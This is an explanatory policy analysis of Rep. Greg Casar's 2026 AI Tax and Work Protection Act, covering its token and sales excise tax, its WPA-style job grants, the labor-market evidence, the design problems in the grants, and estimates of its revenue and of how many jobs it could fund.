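# Job-creation spending in Rep. Casar's 2026 AI unemployment bill

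## What the bill proposes and why

The AI Tax and Work Protection Act (H.R. 10044, "the Act") is a US House bill that would tax large artificial intelligence companies and spend the money on jobs in housing, infrastructure, child care, elder care and other public work. Its lead sponsor is Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat and labor organizer who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Two other Democrats, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Sara Jacobs of California, introduced it with him.

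The Act is modeled on the Works Progress Administration (WPA), the New Deal program through which Franklin Roosevelt's government employed millions of jobless Americans from 1935 to 1943, during the Great Depression. Economists call this approach direct job creation, meaning that public money pays for jobs that would not otherwise exist, rather than for income support or training. Much of the case for or against the Act depends on whether the jobs such a program funds would in fact have existed without it.

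The bill was introduced on 6 August 2026, according to the official record, U.S. Congress' *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), and its sponsors announced it the next day. Some accounts put the introduction in September, probably because *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), published by Fortune on 1 September, placed it "earlier this month". Ro Khanna, a California Democrat whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, signed on as a third cosponsor on 20 August, according to *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary by the bill-tracking site PRIA.

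### The tax, the fund and the agency

The Act would place an excise tax on AI (the AI tax). An excise tax is a tax on the sale or use of a particular product, such as fuel or tobacco, and the seller owes it whether or not the business makes a profit. AI models take in and produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and AI companies commonly price their services by the token. The AI tax would start at 2% of the value of the tokens or 3% of revenue from AI sales, whichever is higher. Some models are "open-weight", which means anyone can download and run them, so there may be no seller to tax. According to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, a company that runs such a model to cut its workforce costs would owe the tax.

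All revenue from the tax would go into a trust fund. The Work Protection Administration, a new agency in the Department of Labor, would use the fund to award grants to states, cities, tribes, nonprofits, unions and educational institutions, which would hire the workers. The New Deal WPA, by contrast, put workers on a federal payroll. The Act also differs from a job guarantee, which gives anyone who wants a public job a legal right to one, with spending that rises to meet demand. Under the Act, applicants would compete for grants, and the fund could pay for only as many jobs as the tax covered.

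The tax rate would climb if unemployment did. The measure that sets it, PRIA reports, is U-4, which is slightly broader than the unemployment rate in the news. The headline rate counts people who have no job and have looked for one in the past four weeks. U-4 adds discouraged workers, who want a job and have searched within the past year but have stopped because they think there is nothing for them:

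U-4 = (unemployed + discouraged workers) ÷ (labor force + discouraged workers)

In May 2026, U-4 was slightly higher than the headline unemployment rate, at 4.6% compared with 4.3%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table A-15. Alternative measures of labor underutilization* (2026). The starting tax rates would apply as long as U-4 stayed at or below 5%.

### Casar's argument

*Tax AI to Create Jobs* (Casar, 2026), an op-ed published in The American Prospect on 28 May, ten weeks before the bill, makes the general case for it. Casar starts from what the industry expects. Businesses justify their spending on AI by promising to spend less on labor, and AI firms sell their products on the same promise. The chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, has predicted unemployment on the scale of the Great Depression. Casar adds that the plan to lay people off does not depend on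 whether AI is good enough to replace them yet. That may well be right for a wave of layoffs, since an employer only has to believe in the technology to act on it. But it does not apply to lasting unemployment, because a firm that dismisses people whose work AI cannot do will sooner or later have to hire again.

The tax code also favors automation. Employers pay payroll taxes on wages and nothing comparable on AI, so a company that automates a job gets what is in effect a tax break. At its starting rates, the AI tax would close little of this gap. A firm that replaces a $60,000 employee with $20,000 a year of AI services saves about $4,600 in payroll tax, at the standard employer rate of 7.65%. A 3% tax on the AI services comes to $600, even if the AI company passes all of it on to the customer. The firm also saves $40,000 on the work itself, far more than either tax amount. At these rates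 the Act would save few jobs by discouraging automation, and nearly all its benefit would have to come from the spending.

The spending rests on Casar's third premise, that plenty of useful human work is going undone, such as caring for an aging population, repairing infrastructure and teaching. Few people would dispute the need, but the work lacks funding, which Casar would raise by taxing AI companies. Because the tax is on use, it would bring in money even if layoffs came before AI companies made a profit. Casar prefers jobs to a universal basic income because he believes most people want to work, and he considers retraining necessary but insufficient when jobs are scarce.

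The op-ed's stated goal is to create jobs as fast as AI eliminates them, adjusting the tax rate as needed. Casar's precedent is the Universal Service Fund, a charge on telephone companies that helps pay for phone service in low-income households and changes every quarter to match the revenue required. The Act's tax rate would match its goal less closely because it would follow U-4, which rises and falls for many reasons. A recession would raise the tax on AI even if AI had nothing to do with it. If AI eliminated a million office jobs while hospitals and builders hired a million people, the rate would not change. No one has a reliable count of jobs lost to AI that could replace U-4 in the formula. According to PRIA, the Act would authorize $20 million a year for the Bureau of Labor Statistics to study AI's effects on work. *Reps. Foushee, Casar Introduce AI Workforce Impact Study Act* (2026),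 from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office, describes a one-time federal study of the same question that the two had already proposed in June.

Casar anticipates the objection that the tax would slow the adoption of AI, and replies that this is "a feature as much as a bug", since workers would gain time to adapt. However, a tax high enough to slow AI use noticeably would also reduce the sales being taxed, which works against the funding plan. Casar answers the objection that the tax would help China by saying that American workers gain nothing from a race to the bottom. This reflects his priorities but leaves open how much a tax of a few percent would cost American companies.

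Rep. Greg Casar would rather prepare for mass job loss that never comes than be unprepared if it does. Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, argues in the statement from Casar's office that if Silicon Valley is wrong about replacing workers, the tax "will raise little revenue". This is true only if AI sales and job losses rise together. Companies might buy a lot of AI to get more out of their existing staff, in which case the tax would raise plenty of money while unemployment stayed low. The Act would then be a standing program of public services rather than insurance against mass unemployment, and would need to be defended as one.

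### AI and jobs so far

The national figures show no sign of a jobs crisis. Unemployment fell from 4.5% (7.8 million people) in November 2025 to 4.0% (6.9 million) in November 2026, according to Carbonaro's *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 441,000 discouraged workers in August (*The Employment Situation*, 2026). If that number has stayed about the same, U-4, which includes discouraged workers as well as the unemployed, was about 4.3% in November, and about 1.2 million more people would have to lose their jobs before the AI tax rose above its starting rates.

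However, a falling unemployment rate can mislead. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reports that employers cut a net 6,000 jobs that month and that the rate fell because about 178,000 people left the labor force, which has shrunk by a million in a year. Economists mostly attribute the decline to an aging population and low immigration. But those who left could also include some people who have given up on finding work, and U-4 would count only a few of them. In August, 5.7 million people outside the labor force said they wanted a job, and the bureau classed fewer than one in twelve of them as discouraged.

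Layoff announcements also suggest that AI has had a small effect on jobs so far. A 2025 report by Foushee counted 54,694 job cuts that year for which AI was a cited factor, about 5% of the more than 1.1 million announced. That count could be too high, because AI is a more flattering reason for layoffs than weak sales, or too low, because it leaves out firms that stop hiring without announcing layoffs.

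The more worrying evidence concerns hiring, especially of young people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, a paper by Stanford economists, was among the first to link weak entry-level employment to AI. The economists suggested that AI can replace beginners more easily than senior staff, whose experience and judgment are harder to automate. In an August 2026 update, they found that the gap in hiring between senior and junior workers had "widened steadily" over the past year, according to *The Solution to the AI Catch-22* (Sperling and Waldman, 2026). This gap compares the two groups, so it does not by itself show how many jobs have been lost.

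Census Bureau economists measured the damage to new graduates in a 2026 working paper, which Sperling and Waldman also cite. They ranked college majors by exposure to AI and looked at the most exposed tenth. After the release of ChatGPT, graduates in those majors became five percentage points less likely to find initial employment, and their initial earnings over a full quarter fell by 13%. That is about what graduates lose by entering the job market in a large recession. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, during a steep rise in interest rates that also hit technology firms, so it is hard to separate the two causes. Sperling helped to announce the Act, but he and Waldman acknowledge in their essay that some economists doubt the link to AI.

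Both sets of findings can be true because entry-level workers are a small part of a labor force of 170 million. Among people over 25 with a bachelor's degree, unemployment was 2.7% in August 2026, the same as a year earlier. A graduate who settles for a lower-paid job counts as employed, so the harm that researchers have measured so far barely affects U-4 and would do little to raise the Act's tax rate.

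Low unemployment could also limit what the first grants achieve. Rainey reported that Carl Weinberg, chief economist at the research firm High Frequency Economics, told clients after the November report that "few idle folks are available to put to work". If he is right, a program that started hiring now would fill many of its posts with people who already had jobs or would soon have found one, so it would add less to total employment than it would in a slump.

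### Where the bill stands in December 2026

The Act went to the House Education and Workforce Committee, on which Casar sits, and the Ways and Means Committee, which handles taxes. Neither appears to have held a hearing on it. There also seems to be no Senate version or cost estimate from the Congressional Budget Office, so any figure for what the tax would raise is currently an outsider's guess.

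The bill's backers include two large unions, AFT, which represents teachers and health workers, and AFSCME, which represents state and local government employees. Both have a stake in the bill because their members do much of the kind of work the grants would fund. Two progressive advocacy groups, Groundwork Action and Demand Progress Action, also support it. OpenAI and Anthropic did not tell Fortune whether they support the proposed AI taxes. However, Osmonbekov reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of AI models and called it a "reasonable solution to the problem". The Act's starting rate on sales is also 3%.

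Several senators have their own bills that respond to the same worry but spend the money differently. Mark Kelly of Arizona proposed a tax on technology companies in September to pay for a fund that Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) describes as labor-focused. The fund would support workers, jobseekers and communities, according to his office's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026). Ron Wyden of Oregon would double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumped, a plan that CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) covered in October. Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants a one-time 50% tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that would give Americans shares in the companies.

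The Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and a sponsor would have to reintroduce it. Casar does not appear to have said publicly whether that will happen. Democrats won the midterm elections and are about to take control of Congress, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), so the next Congress will be friendlier to the bill. But President Trump could veto a new AI tax, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats may also prefer other policies to public jobs. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research group, told Xinhua to expect job incentives and more money for education and training.

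## How a grant would become a job

A county might want to use one of the Act's grants to employ 50 home care aides, who help elderly and disabled people wash, dress and eat at home. It would have to make a series of decisions under the Act's rules, and the plan could fail at most of them. PRIA's summary is the fullest public account of those rules, but it condenses the bill's wording, so it may omit definitions and exceptions.

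### From the tax to the fund

The trust fund would pay for both the new agency and its grants. A federal trust fund is an account on the government's books, and an agency can spend from it only what Congress has appropriated. Congress has made permanent appropriations from some funds, such as Social Security's, and makes yearly ones from others. PRIA's statement that the bill "allows specified appropriations from that fund" fits either arrangement. Under yearly appropriations, a Congress that disliked the program could withhold the grants, including any to the county, while still collecting the tax.

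The money would also take a while to arrive. PRIA describes the tax as annual and applies it to transactions starting one year after enactment. If Congress passed the bill in mid-2027, AI sales would be taxed from mid-2028, and the first full year of receipts might not be in until mid-2029. Collecting the tax in installments would bring in some of the money sooner. Even so, a program meant to help people as AI displaces them would need start-up money from another source or a long warning before the displacement.

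The Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency. If a deep recession counted as one, AI companies could get tax relief just when a higher tax rate was supposed to expand the jobs program.

Up to 20% of the fund each year could pay for training under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), the main federal law on job training. If the 3% tax covered $200 billion of AI sales a year, a figure assumed for illustration, it would raise $6 billion. Training could take up to $1.2 billion of that, leaving at least $4.8 billion for grants and for running the agency. Some of the training could prepare people for the jobs that the grants fund. For example, home health aides at agencies that Medicare pays need at least 75 hours of training, and the county's recruits might get theirs this way. Under PRIA, the training share would start in fiscal year 2027,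 which began on 1 October 2026, so a reintroduced bill would need new dates.

### Winning the grant

Neither PRIA nor Rep. Greg Casar's office lists for-profit companies among the employers that could apply, yet private agencies employ many home care aides. The county could hire its 50 aides directly, but it is unclear whether it could use the grant to pay a private agency to hire them.

The program's scope includes elder care, which the tax reporter Leddy mentions along with scientific research in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. PRIA counts 17 eligible fields and names child care, education, health, housing, infrastructure, conservation and local news. The new agency's reviewers would have to rank 50 aides against a bridge repair crew and a local newsroom, with no common measure of their value. The easy option would be to count jobs per dollar, but that would favor care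 work, where most of the money goes to wages, over construction, where much of it goes to materials.

The new agency would probably run its grant competitions much as the Labor Department does. The department announces the money and the conditions, and applicants submit a plan and a budget. The U.S. Department of Labor's *2026 Funding Opportunity Announcement Application Guide* (2026) lists the standard requirements for applying for an award and administering it. So the county would have to show that its residents need the care, explain where it would find 50 aides, budget for the jobs, and keep records to federal standards throughout the grant.

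Awards could be slow, especially at first, because a new agency has to recruit staff, write rules and find reviewers before it can announce any. A county that applied in spring might get its answer the following year, after its best candidates had taken other work. But fast grants are more likely to pay for jobs that would have existed anyway, because applicants who can start at once tend to have a project already planned, and sometimes already funded.

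Competition also favors places that are good at writing applications, which may not be the places that most need the money. A small rural county may leave applications to a finance clerk, while a large suburban county with half the unemployment employs people who write them for a living. PRIA mentions no money reserved for places with high unemployment. Even a bill aimed at such places can have this problem. In February 2026 Bonnie Watson Coleman, a New Jersey Democrat, proposed a small pilot program for areas with very high unemployment. congress.wiki's *Federal Jobs Guarantee Development Act of 2026*, a summary of that bill, warns that its demands for detailed data, IT systems and matching funds could strain small governments and deter them from applying.

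The new agency would help poorer counties more reliably by setting money aside for them and giving them a shorter application form than by having states apply on their behalf. A state may have its own reasons for favoring some counties over others.

An applicant can also win with a good proposal without being a good employer. A county that has never run a home care service, for example, would need supervisors, a scheduling system and insurance before its first aide visited anyone. The new agency could reduce this risk by paying for a few aides first and the rest once the service was running, though this would add further delay.

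### Choosing the workers

If the county won a grant, it would have to hire adults, but PRIA mentions no requirement that they be unemployed or have lost their previous jobs to AI. Rep. Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, describes the beneficiaries as "workers who may be left behind by the AI transition" in a statement that Leddy quotes, but that describes the bill's purpose. Unless the bill contains an eligibility rule that PRIA left out, the county could hire any adult.

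The county's strongest candidates for the 50 jobs would probably be experienced aides who already worked for private agencies nearby. If the county hired only from those agencies, they would have 50 vacancies. Total employment would rise only as the agencies filled those vacancies with people who would otherwise have been out of work. That might take weeks in a slump. With unemployment at 4%, it could take much longer, and some of the agencies' clients would go without care in the meantime.

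The Ready to Work Act, which Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland introduced in September, would instead fund temporary jobs for the long-term unemployed, a group of about 2 million people, according to *Van Hollen Bill Would Create Federally Backed Jobs For Long-Term Unemployed Workers* (Brown, 2026). Limiting the jobs to this group makes it more likely that each one raises total employment. But it also gives the county fewer people to choose from, and not everyone who needs a job can safely look after a frail person alone in their home.

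Limiting the jobs to people displaced by AI would be harder to administer, because employers seldom document that AI was the reason for a layoff. The evidence of harm is also strongest for new graduates in exposed fields, most of whom had no job to lose. Requiring applicants to have looked for work for some minimum period would cover both graduates and laid-off workers, and no one would have to prove that AI caused their unemployment.

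### The job itself

Each aide would have to work at least 30 hours a week. Home care often consists of short visits, mostly in the mornings and evenings, so the county would have to schedule several clients for each aide and allow for travel between them. The minimum would protect workers from jobs that offer only a few scattered hours, but it would also exclude people who want to work fewer hours, including many who look after relatives.

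A person would have to perform the main duties of each job. Without this rule, an employer could take a grant for a worker, hand the work to an AI system and keep the person on as a nominal supervisor. The rule would make no difference to aides, since an AI model cannot physically help someone out of the bath. It would be much harder to apply to a local newspaper where AI drafts the articles and a reporter checks them, or to a laboratory where AI does the analysis. The new agency would have to decide which duties are main duties and whether a person who directs and corrects an AI system is performing them. A strict reading would fund people to work without tools that everyone else in their occupation uses, while a loose one would leave the rule with no effect.

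The rule also seems to cover only the funded jobs, so the county could hire 50 aides with federal money and automate its benefits office in the same year.

The new agency would give priority to permanent full-time jobs. This makes sense for people whose old occupation is not coming back, and it would spare clients a constant turnover of aides. But grants normally run for a fixed term, and the AI tax rate would come down again when U-4 did, so a county that promised 50 permanent jobs would risk having to pay for them itself later. A cautious county might not apply, and others might call the jobs permanent but end them with the grant. Temporary jobs are easier to end when the labor market recovers, but permanent ones are the better choice if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor, as the bill's sponsors fear.

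### Pay, benefits and union rights

Pay would have to meet the "applicable minimums", in PRIA's words. Congress's official record lists the federal minimum wage law among the statutes the bill cites. That law sets a floor of $7.25 an hour, although many states and cities require more. At $7.25, a 30-hour-a-week job pays $11,310 a year. In most of the country, no county could recruit aides at that wage, so the local labor market would usually determine their pay, rather than the Act's wage floor.

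The benefits would matter much more. The county would have to offer health coverage comparable to the Federal Employees Health Benefits Program, in which the government pays roughly 70% of its employees' premiums. "Comparable" could refer only to the care a plan covers, or also to the worker's share of the premium. For a low-paid aide, that share is at least as important, because a generous plan is of little use to someone who cannot afford it. Many county governments already offer similar coverage, but small nonprofits often do not. A nonprofit without it would have to buy its grant-funded workers a better plan than its other staff have, or upgrade everyone at its own expense.

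Aides would also get at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. The existing federal leave law, which the bill cites, entitles many workers to 12 weeks of unpaid leave. If five of the 50 aides took the full 12 weeks in one year, the county would owe 60 weeks of pay, slightly more than a year's pay for one aide, and would still have to find someone to visit their clients. Such expenses raise the cost per job, so the fund can pay for fewer jobs.

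The record also lists the section of the National Labor Relations Act that gives employees the right to organize. That law does not cover state and local government employees. Unless the bill extended the federal right to them, aides on the county's payroll would therefore depend on state laws for the right to bargain collectively, and those laws vary widely. Aides at a nonprofit with the same grant would normally have the federal right already.

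The biggest open question about pay for construction jobs is whether the Davis-Bacon Act would apply. This 1931 law requires contractors on federal construction projects to pay at least the local prevailing wage for each trade, which the Labor Department determines. By itself, it covers only contracts that the federal or District of Columbia government signs. Many laws that authorize federal grants extend it to the projects those grants fund. The record's list of the bill's citations does not include title 40 of the US Code, which contains Davis-Bacon. This suggests that the bill's grants would not require prevailing wages, but does not prove it, since a bill can require them without citing title 40. A housing project that also used other federal money might have to pay prevailing wages anyway.

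### Replacing existing staff

Suppose the county already pays for 20 aides from its own budget. It wins a grant for 50 more, and over the next two years it lets the 20 old posts lapse and spends the savings on roads. The new agency would count 50 funded jobs, but the county would have only 30 more aides than before. Economists call this fiscal substitution, and it was a well-known problem in earlier federal jobs programs.

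Preventing it takes two rules. One forbids employers from dismissing or demoting current staff to make room for funded workers. The other requires employers to maintain their own spending, so that federal money adds to it. PRIA mentions neither. WIOA bans displacing current employees, and that ban would presumably apply to the training share of the fund. But the record lists only the sections of WIOA that contain its purposes and definitions, and the ban is elsewhere in that law. The bill could contain its own ban without citing any statute. If it doesn't, this is the most serious gap in the grant rules and one of the easier ones to fix in the bill's text.

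A ban on dismissals is fairly easy to enforce because a dismissed worker can complain. It would be harder to keep a county from using the grant to replace its own hiring, because no one would have been dismissed. The new agency would have to judge how many aides the county would have employed without the grant, and the county itself may not know.

### Reports

The agency's director would have to report on the grants and the jobs within one year of the first award, and every year after. The first report could easily come too early to show much, since a county may need months to recruit after winning a grant. To be more useful than a count of people hired, later reports would need to show whether the workers were unemployed beforehand, how many similar staff the employer had before the grant, and who still had a job after it ended. PRIA's summary does not specify whether the reports would include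 this information.

Competitive grants would offer a good way to measure additional jobs if the new agency kept its application scores. Counties that narrowly won a grant should resemble those that narrowly missed one, so comparing the number of aides working in each group a few years later would give a fair estimate of how many jobs the money added. That estimate would account for substitution and for hiring from private agencies within the same county.

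The Act would also authorize a Bureau of Labor Statistics study to track how AI affects work across the economy, including lower pay, shorter hours and the growth of temporary jobs. The authorization would cover fiscal years 2027 to 2031, but Congress would still have to provide the money. The study could show whether AI is harming workers in ways that U-4 does not measure, such as worse terms for people who keep their jobs, but it would not show whether the grants worked.

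### Grants, a federal payroll and a right to a job

Someone in this county who had just lost an office job could compete for one of 50 posts if the county had won its grant under the Act. If the county had lost or never applied, there would be no posts, and the person would have no claim against anyone.

The New Deal's WPA employed its workers directly, but local governments proposed most of the projects and paid part of their cost. Most workers had to show that they were in need. A federal employer can start a project where no local body is able to run one, which would help a county without a grant writer, but it needs its own supervisors, payroll and offices all over the country. The Act would avoid building most of that by relying on existing employers. As a result, jobs would go to places with capable employers, which are not necessarily the places where people are out of work.

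A job guarantee would give the laid-off office worker a legal claim to a job. Ayanna Pressley, a Massachusetts Democrat, reintroduced a resolution calling for one on 17 September 2026. Her office, in *With Unemployment Rising Under Trump, Pressley Renews Call for Federal Job Guarantee* (2026), describes an "enforceable legal right to a quality job" for every person. The federal government would pay, local communities would run the program, and public jobs would be open to all adults seeking work. The jobs would be much like the Act's, in child care, elder care, transit and the environment. But the office says the guarantee goes beyond a "project-based approach", which is a fair description of the Act's grants. A guarantee would have to provide work for everyone who wants it, not just for the number of workers a project needs.

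The idea is much older than the worry about AI. Ayanna Pressley's office summarizes an earlier version in *Federal Jobs Guarantee Resolution* (2024), which traces the idea to the right to a "useful and remunerative" job in Franklin Roosevelt's proposed Economic Bill of Rights, and to Sadie Alexander, the first Black economist in the United States. That version, *Recognizing the duty of the Federal Government* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024), is a resolution recognizing a duty "to create a Federal job guarantee". A resolution of this kind states a position and would not set up a program or spend money even if the House adopted it. The Act is therefore much closer to something an agency could carry out.

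A right to a job cannot have a fixed budget, because it applies equally to everyone who claims it. The Root reported that funding in the 2024 version would be non-discretionary, so Congress could not easily cut it in a budget dispute. The latest version would pay at least $25 an hour, according to Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026). That is $39,000 a year at 30 hours a week. Wages alone for a million people would cost $39 billion a year, more than six times the AI tax revenue in the $6 billion example. People with jobs would also apply, since many earn less than $25 an hour. Ayanna Pressley's office regards this as an advantage, because low-wage employers would have to raise pay and benefits to keep their staff.

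A guarantee would also respond faster to a wave of layoffs. Its spending would rise as soon as people claimed their jobs, which is why Pressley's office calls it an automatic stabilizer. The Act's spending is also meant to grow with unemployment, but only after U-4 rises above 5%, companies pay the higher rate, and the new agency holds another competition. That could easily take more than a year, and a short recession might be over by then.

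The main practical argument for grants is that the employer decides what work it needs and who can do it. If 50 office workers in the county lost their jobs, few of them might want to be home care aides, and some would be bad at it. The county could recruit other people under the Act, but a guarantee would also require it to find useful work for the 50, near their homes and within a reasonable time. Pressley's program would rely on local bodies to find this work, so weak local governments would still be a problem, although they would not have to compete with strong ones.

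Watson Coleman's pilot combines the two approaches by having places compete for grants and guaranteeing jobs to residents of the winning places. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Federal Jobs Guarantee Development Act of 2026* (2026), the Labor Secretary would make grants for local job guarantee programs. Up to 15 local or tribal governments would win three-year awards, according to congress.wiki, with open-ended federal funding of "such sums as may be necessary". A pilot this small would do little for national unemployment, but it would show how many people accept a guaranteed job when offered one, which is the number that most affects the cost of a national guarantee.

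## Estimating the revenue and the number of jobs it could pay for

The number of jobs the Act could support depends on how much the AI tax raises, how much of that goes to training, and what one job costs per year. At roughly today's AI sales, the Act could pay for tens of thousands of jobs. With 6.9 million people unemployed, the fund would need a much higher tax rate or a much larger AI industry to significantly reduce mass unemployment.

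### The tax formula

While U-4 is at or below 5%, a company's tax for the year would be:

AI tax = the larger of (2% × V) and (3% × S)

V is the fair market value of the tokens that the company's models process. According to PRIA, S is the company's revenue from AI services plus certain transactions with affiliated companies. Counting those transactions makes it harder for a company to reduce S by selling AI to a subsidiary at an artificially low price.

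The token amount is larger than the sales amount only when V is more than 1.5 times S. For a company that sells all its tokens at the going price, V and S are about equal, so it would pay 3% of sales. The token amount can be larger when a company gives AI away. Suppose a company sells $10 billion of AI services and also runs a free chatbot whose tokens would have cost $8 billion at its normal prices. The sales amount is $300 million, and the token amount, calculated on $18 billion, is $360 million. Cheap subscriptions can have the same effect. If a customer pays $200 a month and uses tokens worth $400, the token amount is $8 and the sales amount is $6.

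AI companies also run their own models to write code and do research, and the tokens they use have a market value too. But PRIA mentions exclusions for some research and nonprofit uses, which could remove much of this in-house use from V.

Some critics doubt that a tax authority can define a token. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, who heads the American Action Forum, a center-right research group, raised the problem in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). The Act avoids most of this problem by taxing the value of tokens instead of their number. If a company made its tokens twice as long, it would process half as many and charge twice as much for each, so V would stay the same. Free tokens would be harder to value because prices differ widely between models and large customers get discounts.

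In a New York Times interview reprinted in MATR's *The bill to tax A.I. tokens* (2026), Rep. Greg Casar said the bill taxes the higher of the two amounts to stop companies from "gaming the system" by redefining tokens. In May, he had proposed computing power as the second measure, along with a higher rate for large corporate users than for individuals. Sales are a better choice than computing power because companies already record them for their accounts. PRIA's summary does not mention different rates for corporations and individuals.

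The summaries of the bill do not give the rates that would apply once U-4 passed 5%. PRIA reports only that the bill's formulas raise both percentages, and Rep. Greg Casar's office says only that the tax would go up with unemployment. Any higher rate in the estimates below is therefore an assumption.

### What the tax would raise

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). A 3% tax on that would be $1.5 billion a year. This may be slightly high for 2026, because annualized revenue projects a recent period over a whole year, while the tax would apply to actual sales. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $10 billion. At that pace, the tax would be $1.2 billion a year. But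 OpenAI has many free users, and if the tokens it processed in a year were worth more than $75 billion, the token amount would exceed the sales amount.

The revenue estimate also depends on how a sale is defined. A widely reported figure of $70 billion for OpenAI's annualized revenue included the full value of sales through partners, according to Axios's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026). A 3% tax on the extra $20 billion would raise $600 million a year. The bill would have to specify whether OpenAI, the partner or both owed the tax on those sales.

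Anthropic counts partner sales in full, Axios reported, so adding its published revenue to OpenAI's $50 billion would mix two definitions of revenue. Google and Microsoft sell much of their AI inside search, office software and cloud contracts, and could argue with the Treasury about how much of the price is for AI. There is therefore no reliable total for the sales the Act would tax.

The $6 billion example assumes $200 billion of taxed sales, or four times OpenAI's annualized revenue. That is probably too high for 2026. It is more plausible for 2028 or 2029, when the tax could first raise money, because OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was almost three times that of a year earlier. But its annualized revenue hardly changed in October and November, so the rapid growth may not continue.

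Adam Michel, who directs tax policy studies at the libertarian Cato Institute, cites a much larger, optimistic projection of $1.4 trillion in AI spending in 2027 in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* (2026). A 3% tax on all of that spending would raise $42 billion. However, such projections usually include chips and data centers, which AI companies buy rather than sell, so the tax probably wouldn't apply to most of it.

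For comparison, Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, has proposed a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on the electricity that large data centers use. Leddy reports that she expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year. That is slightly more than the AI tax would raise from OpenAI. Her tax would also be much easier to administer, because utilities already meter electricity.

The federal budget would also gain less than the trust fund received. Congress's estimators usually assume that an excise tax reduces income and payroll tax receipts by roughly a quarter of what it raises, because companies have less left for profits and wages. In the $6 billion example, the government as a whole would collect only about $4.5 billion more a year, so the deficit would grow by about $1.5 billion a year if the fund spent all $6 billion.

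### The cost of one job

A funded job costs much more than its wage. The table estimates the yearly cost of a full-time home care aide and a full-time construction laborer.

| Yearly cost | Home care aide | Construction laborer |
|---|---|---|
| Wage | $35,000 | $46,000 |
| Employer payroll tax (7.65%) | $2,700 | $3,500 |
| Health coverage | $14,000 | $14,000 |
| Insurance and cover for leave | $1,800 | $4,600 |
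| Supervision | $6,000 | $12,000 |
| Travel, materials and equipment | $3,000 | $30,000 |
| Administration (15% of the above) | $9,400 | $16,500 |
| **Total** | **about $72,000** | **about $127,000** |

The wages are close to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' medians for May 2024, so they are now a little low. The health figure is $14,000 because the Act requires coverage comparable to that of federal employees. The government pays roughly $8,000 a year toward a single employee's premium and nearly $20,000 toward a family's, and the figure is the midpoint. The administration rate is 15%, which federal rules let many grant recipients charge if they have not negotiated their own rate.

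The remaining costs are assumptions. Supervision is based on one supervisor for every 15 aides or 10 laborers. Materials are the least certain cost, because a crew that clears trails needs little more than tools and transport, while materials for a crew that builds apartments can easily cost more than its wages.

An even mix of the two jobs costs an average of about $99,000 per job, so $100,000 is a reasonable round figure. The cost would be lower if the program mostly funded care and higher if it mostly built housing.

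The Act's minimum of 30 hours a week could make the number of jobs misleading. An aide working 30 hours would earn about $26,000 but cost about $58,000, because health coverage costs the same as for a full-time aide. An employer offering 30-hour jobs could hire about a quarter more aides with the same grant, but they would provide fewer total hours of care. Counting paid hours would give the new agency a more accurate measure.

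### From revenue to jobs

The number of funded jobs is:

jobs = revenue × (1 − training share) ÷ cost per job

In the $6 billion example, the fund could pay for 60,000 jobs at an average cost of $100,000 each, or 48,000 if a fifth of the money goes to training. With the same training share, it could pay for about 67,000 aides or 38,000 laborers. OpenAI's $1.5 billion would support 12,000 jobs at the average cost, again with a fifth going to training. The new agency's expenses would also come out of the fund, and each 1% of the fund spent on them would mean about 500 fewer jobs.

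Not all of these jobs would add to total employment. If half of the 48,000 workers would have had work anyway, or filled posts that a county would otherwise have funded, total employment would rise by 24,000.

One percentage point of unemployment is about 1.7 million people. Employing all of them at $100,000 each would cost $170 billion a year, or $212.5 billion if a fifth of the fund went to training. The tax rate needed depends on how large AI sales are:

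| Taxed AI sales | Rate needed | Rate needed if a fifth goes to training |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion (OpenAI alone) | 340% | 425% |
| $200 billion (the $6 billion example) | 85% | 106% |
| $1.4 trillion | 12% | 15% |
| $5.7 trillion | 3% | 3.75% |

At the starting rate, taxed sales would have to reach $5.7 trillion, roughly a sixth the size of the US economy, to pay for enough jobs to offset one percentage point of unemployment.

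These figures also assume that customers would buy as much AI after the tax as before. Suppose AI companies pass the whole tax on to their customers, and each 1% rise in price reduces AI use by about *e*%. If sales without the tax are S₀ and the tax rate is *t*, then:

revenue = S₀ × *t* ÷ (1 + *t*)^*e*

At a 3% rate, the size of the response barely affects revenue. With $200 billion of sales, the tax raises $5.8 billion if *e* is 1 and $5.7 billion if *e* is 2. At high rates, the response affects revenue more than anything else does. If *e* is 1, raising $170 billion would take a rate of 567%. If *e* is 2, no rate would raise more than $50 billion, enough for 500,000 jobs before setting aside any share for training. Michel makes the same point without numbers, calling the tax base "too small and too elastic".

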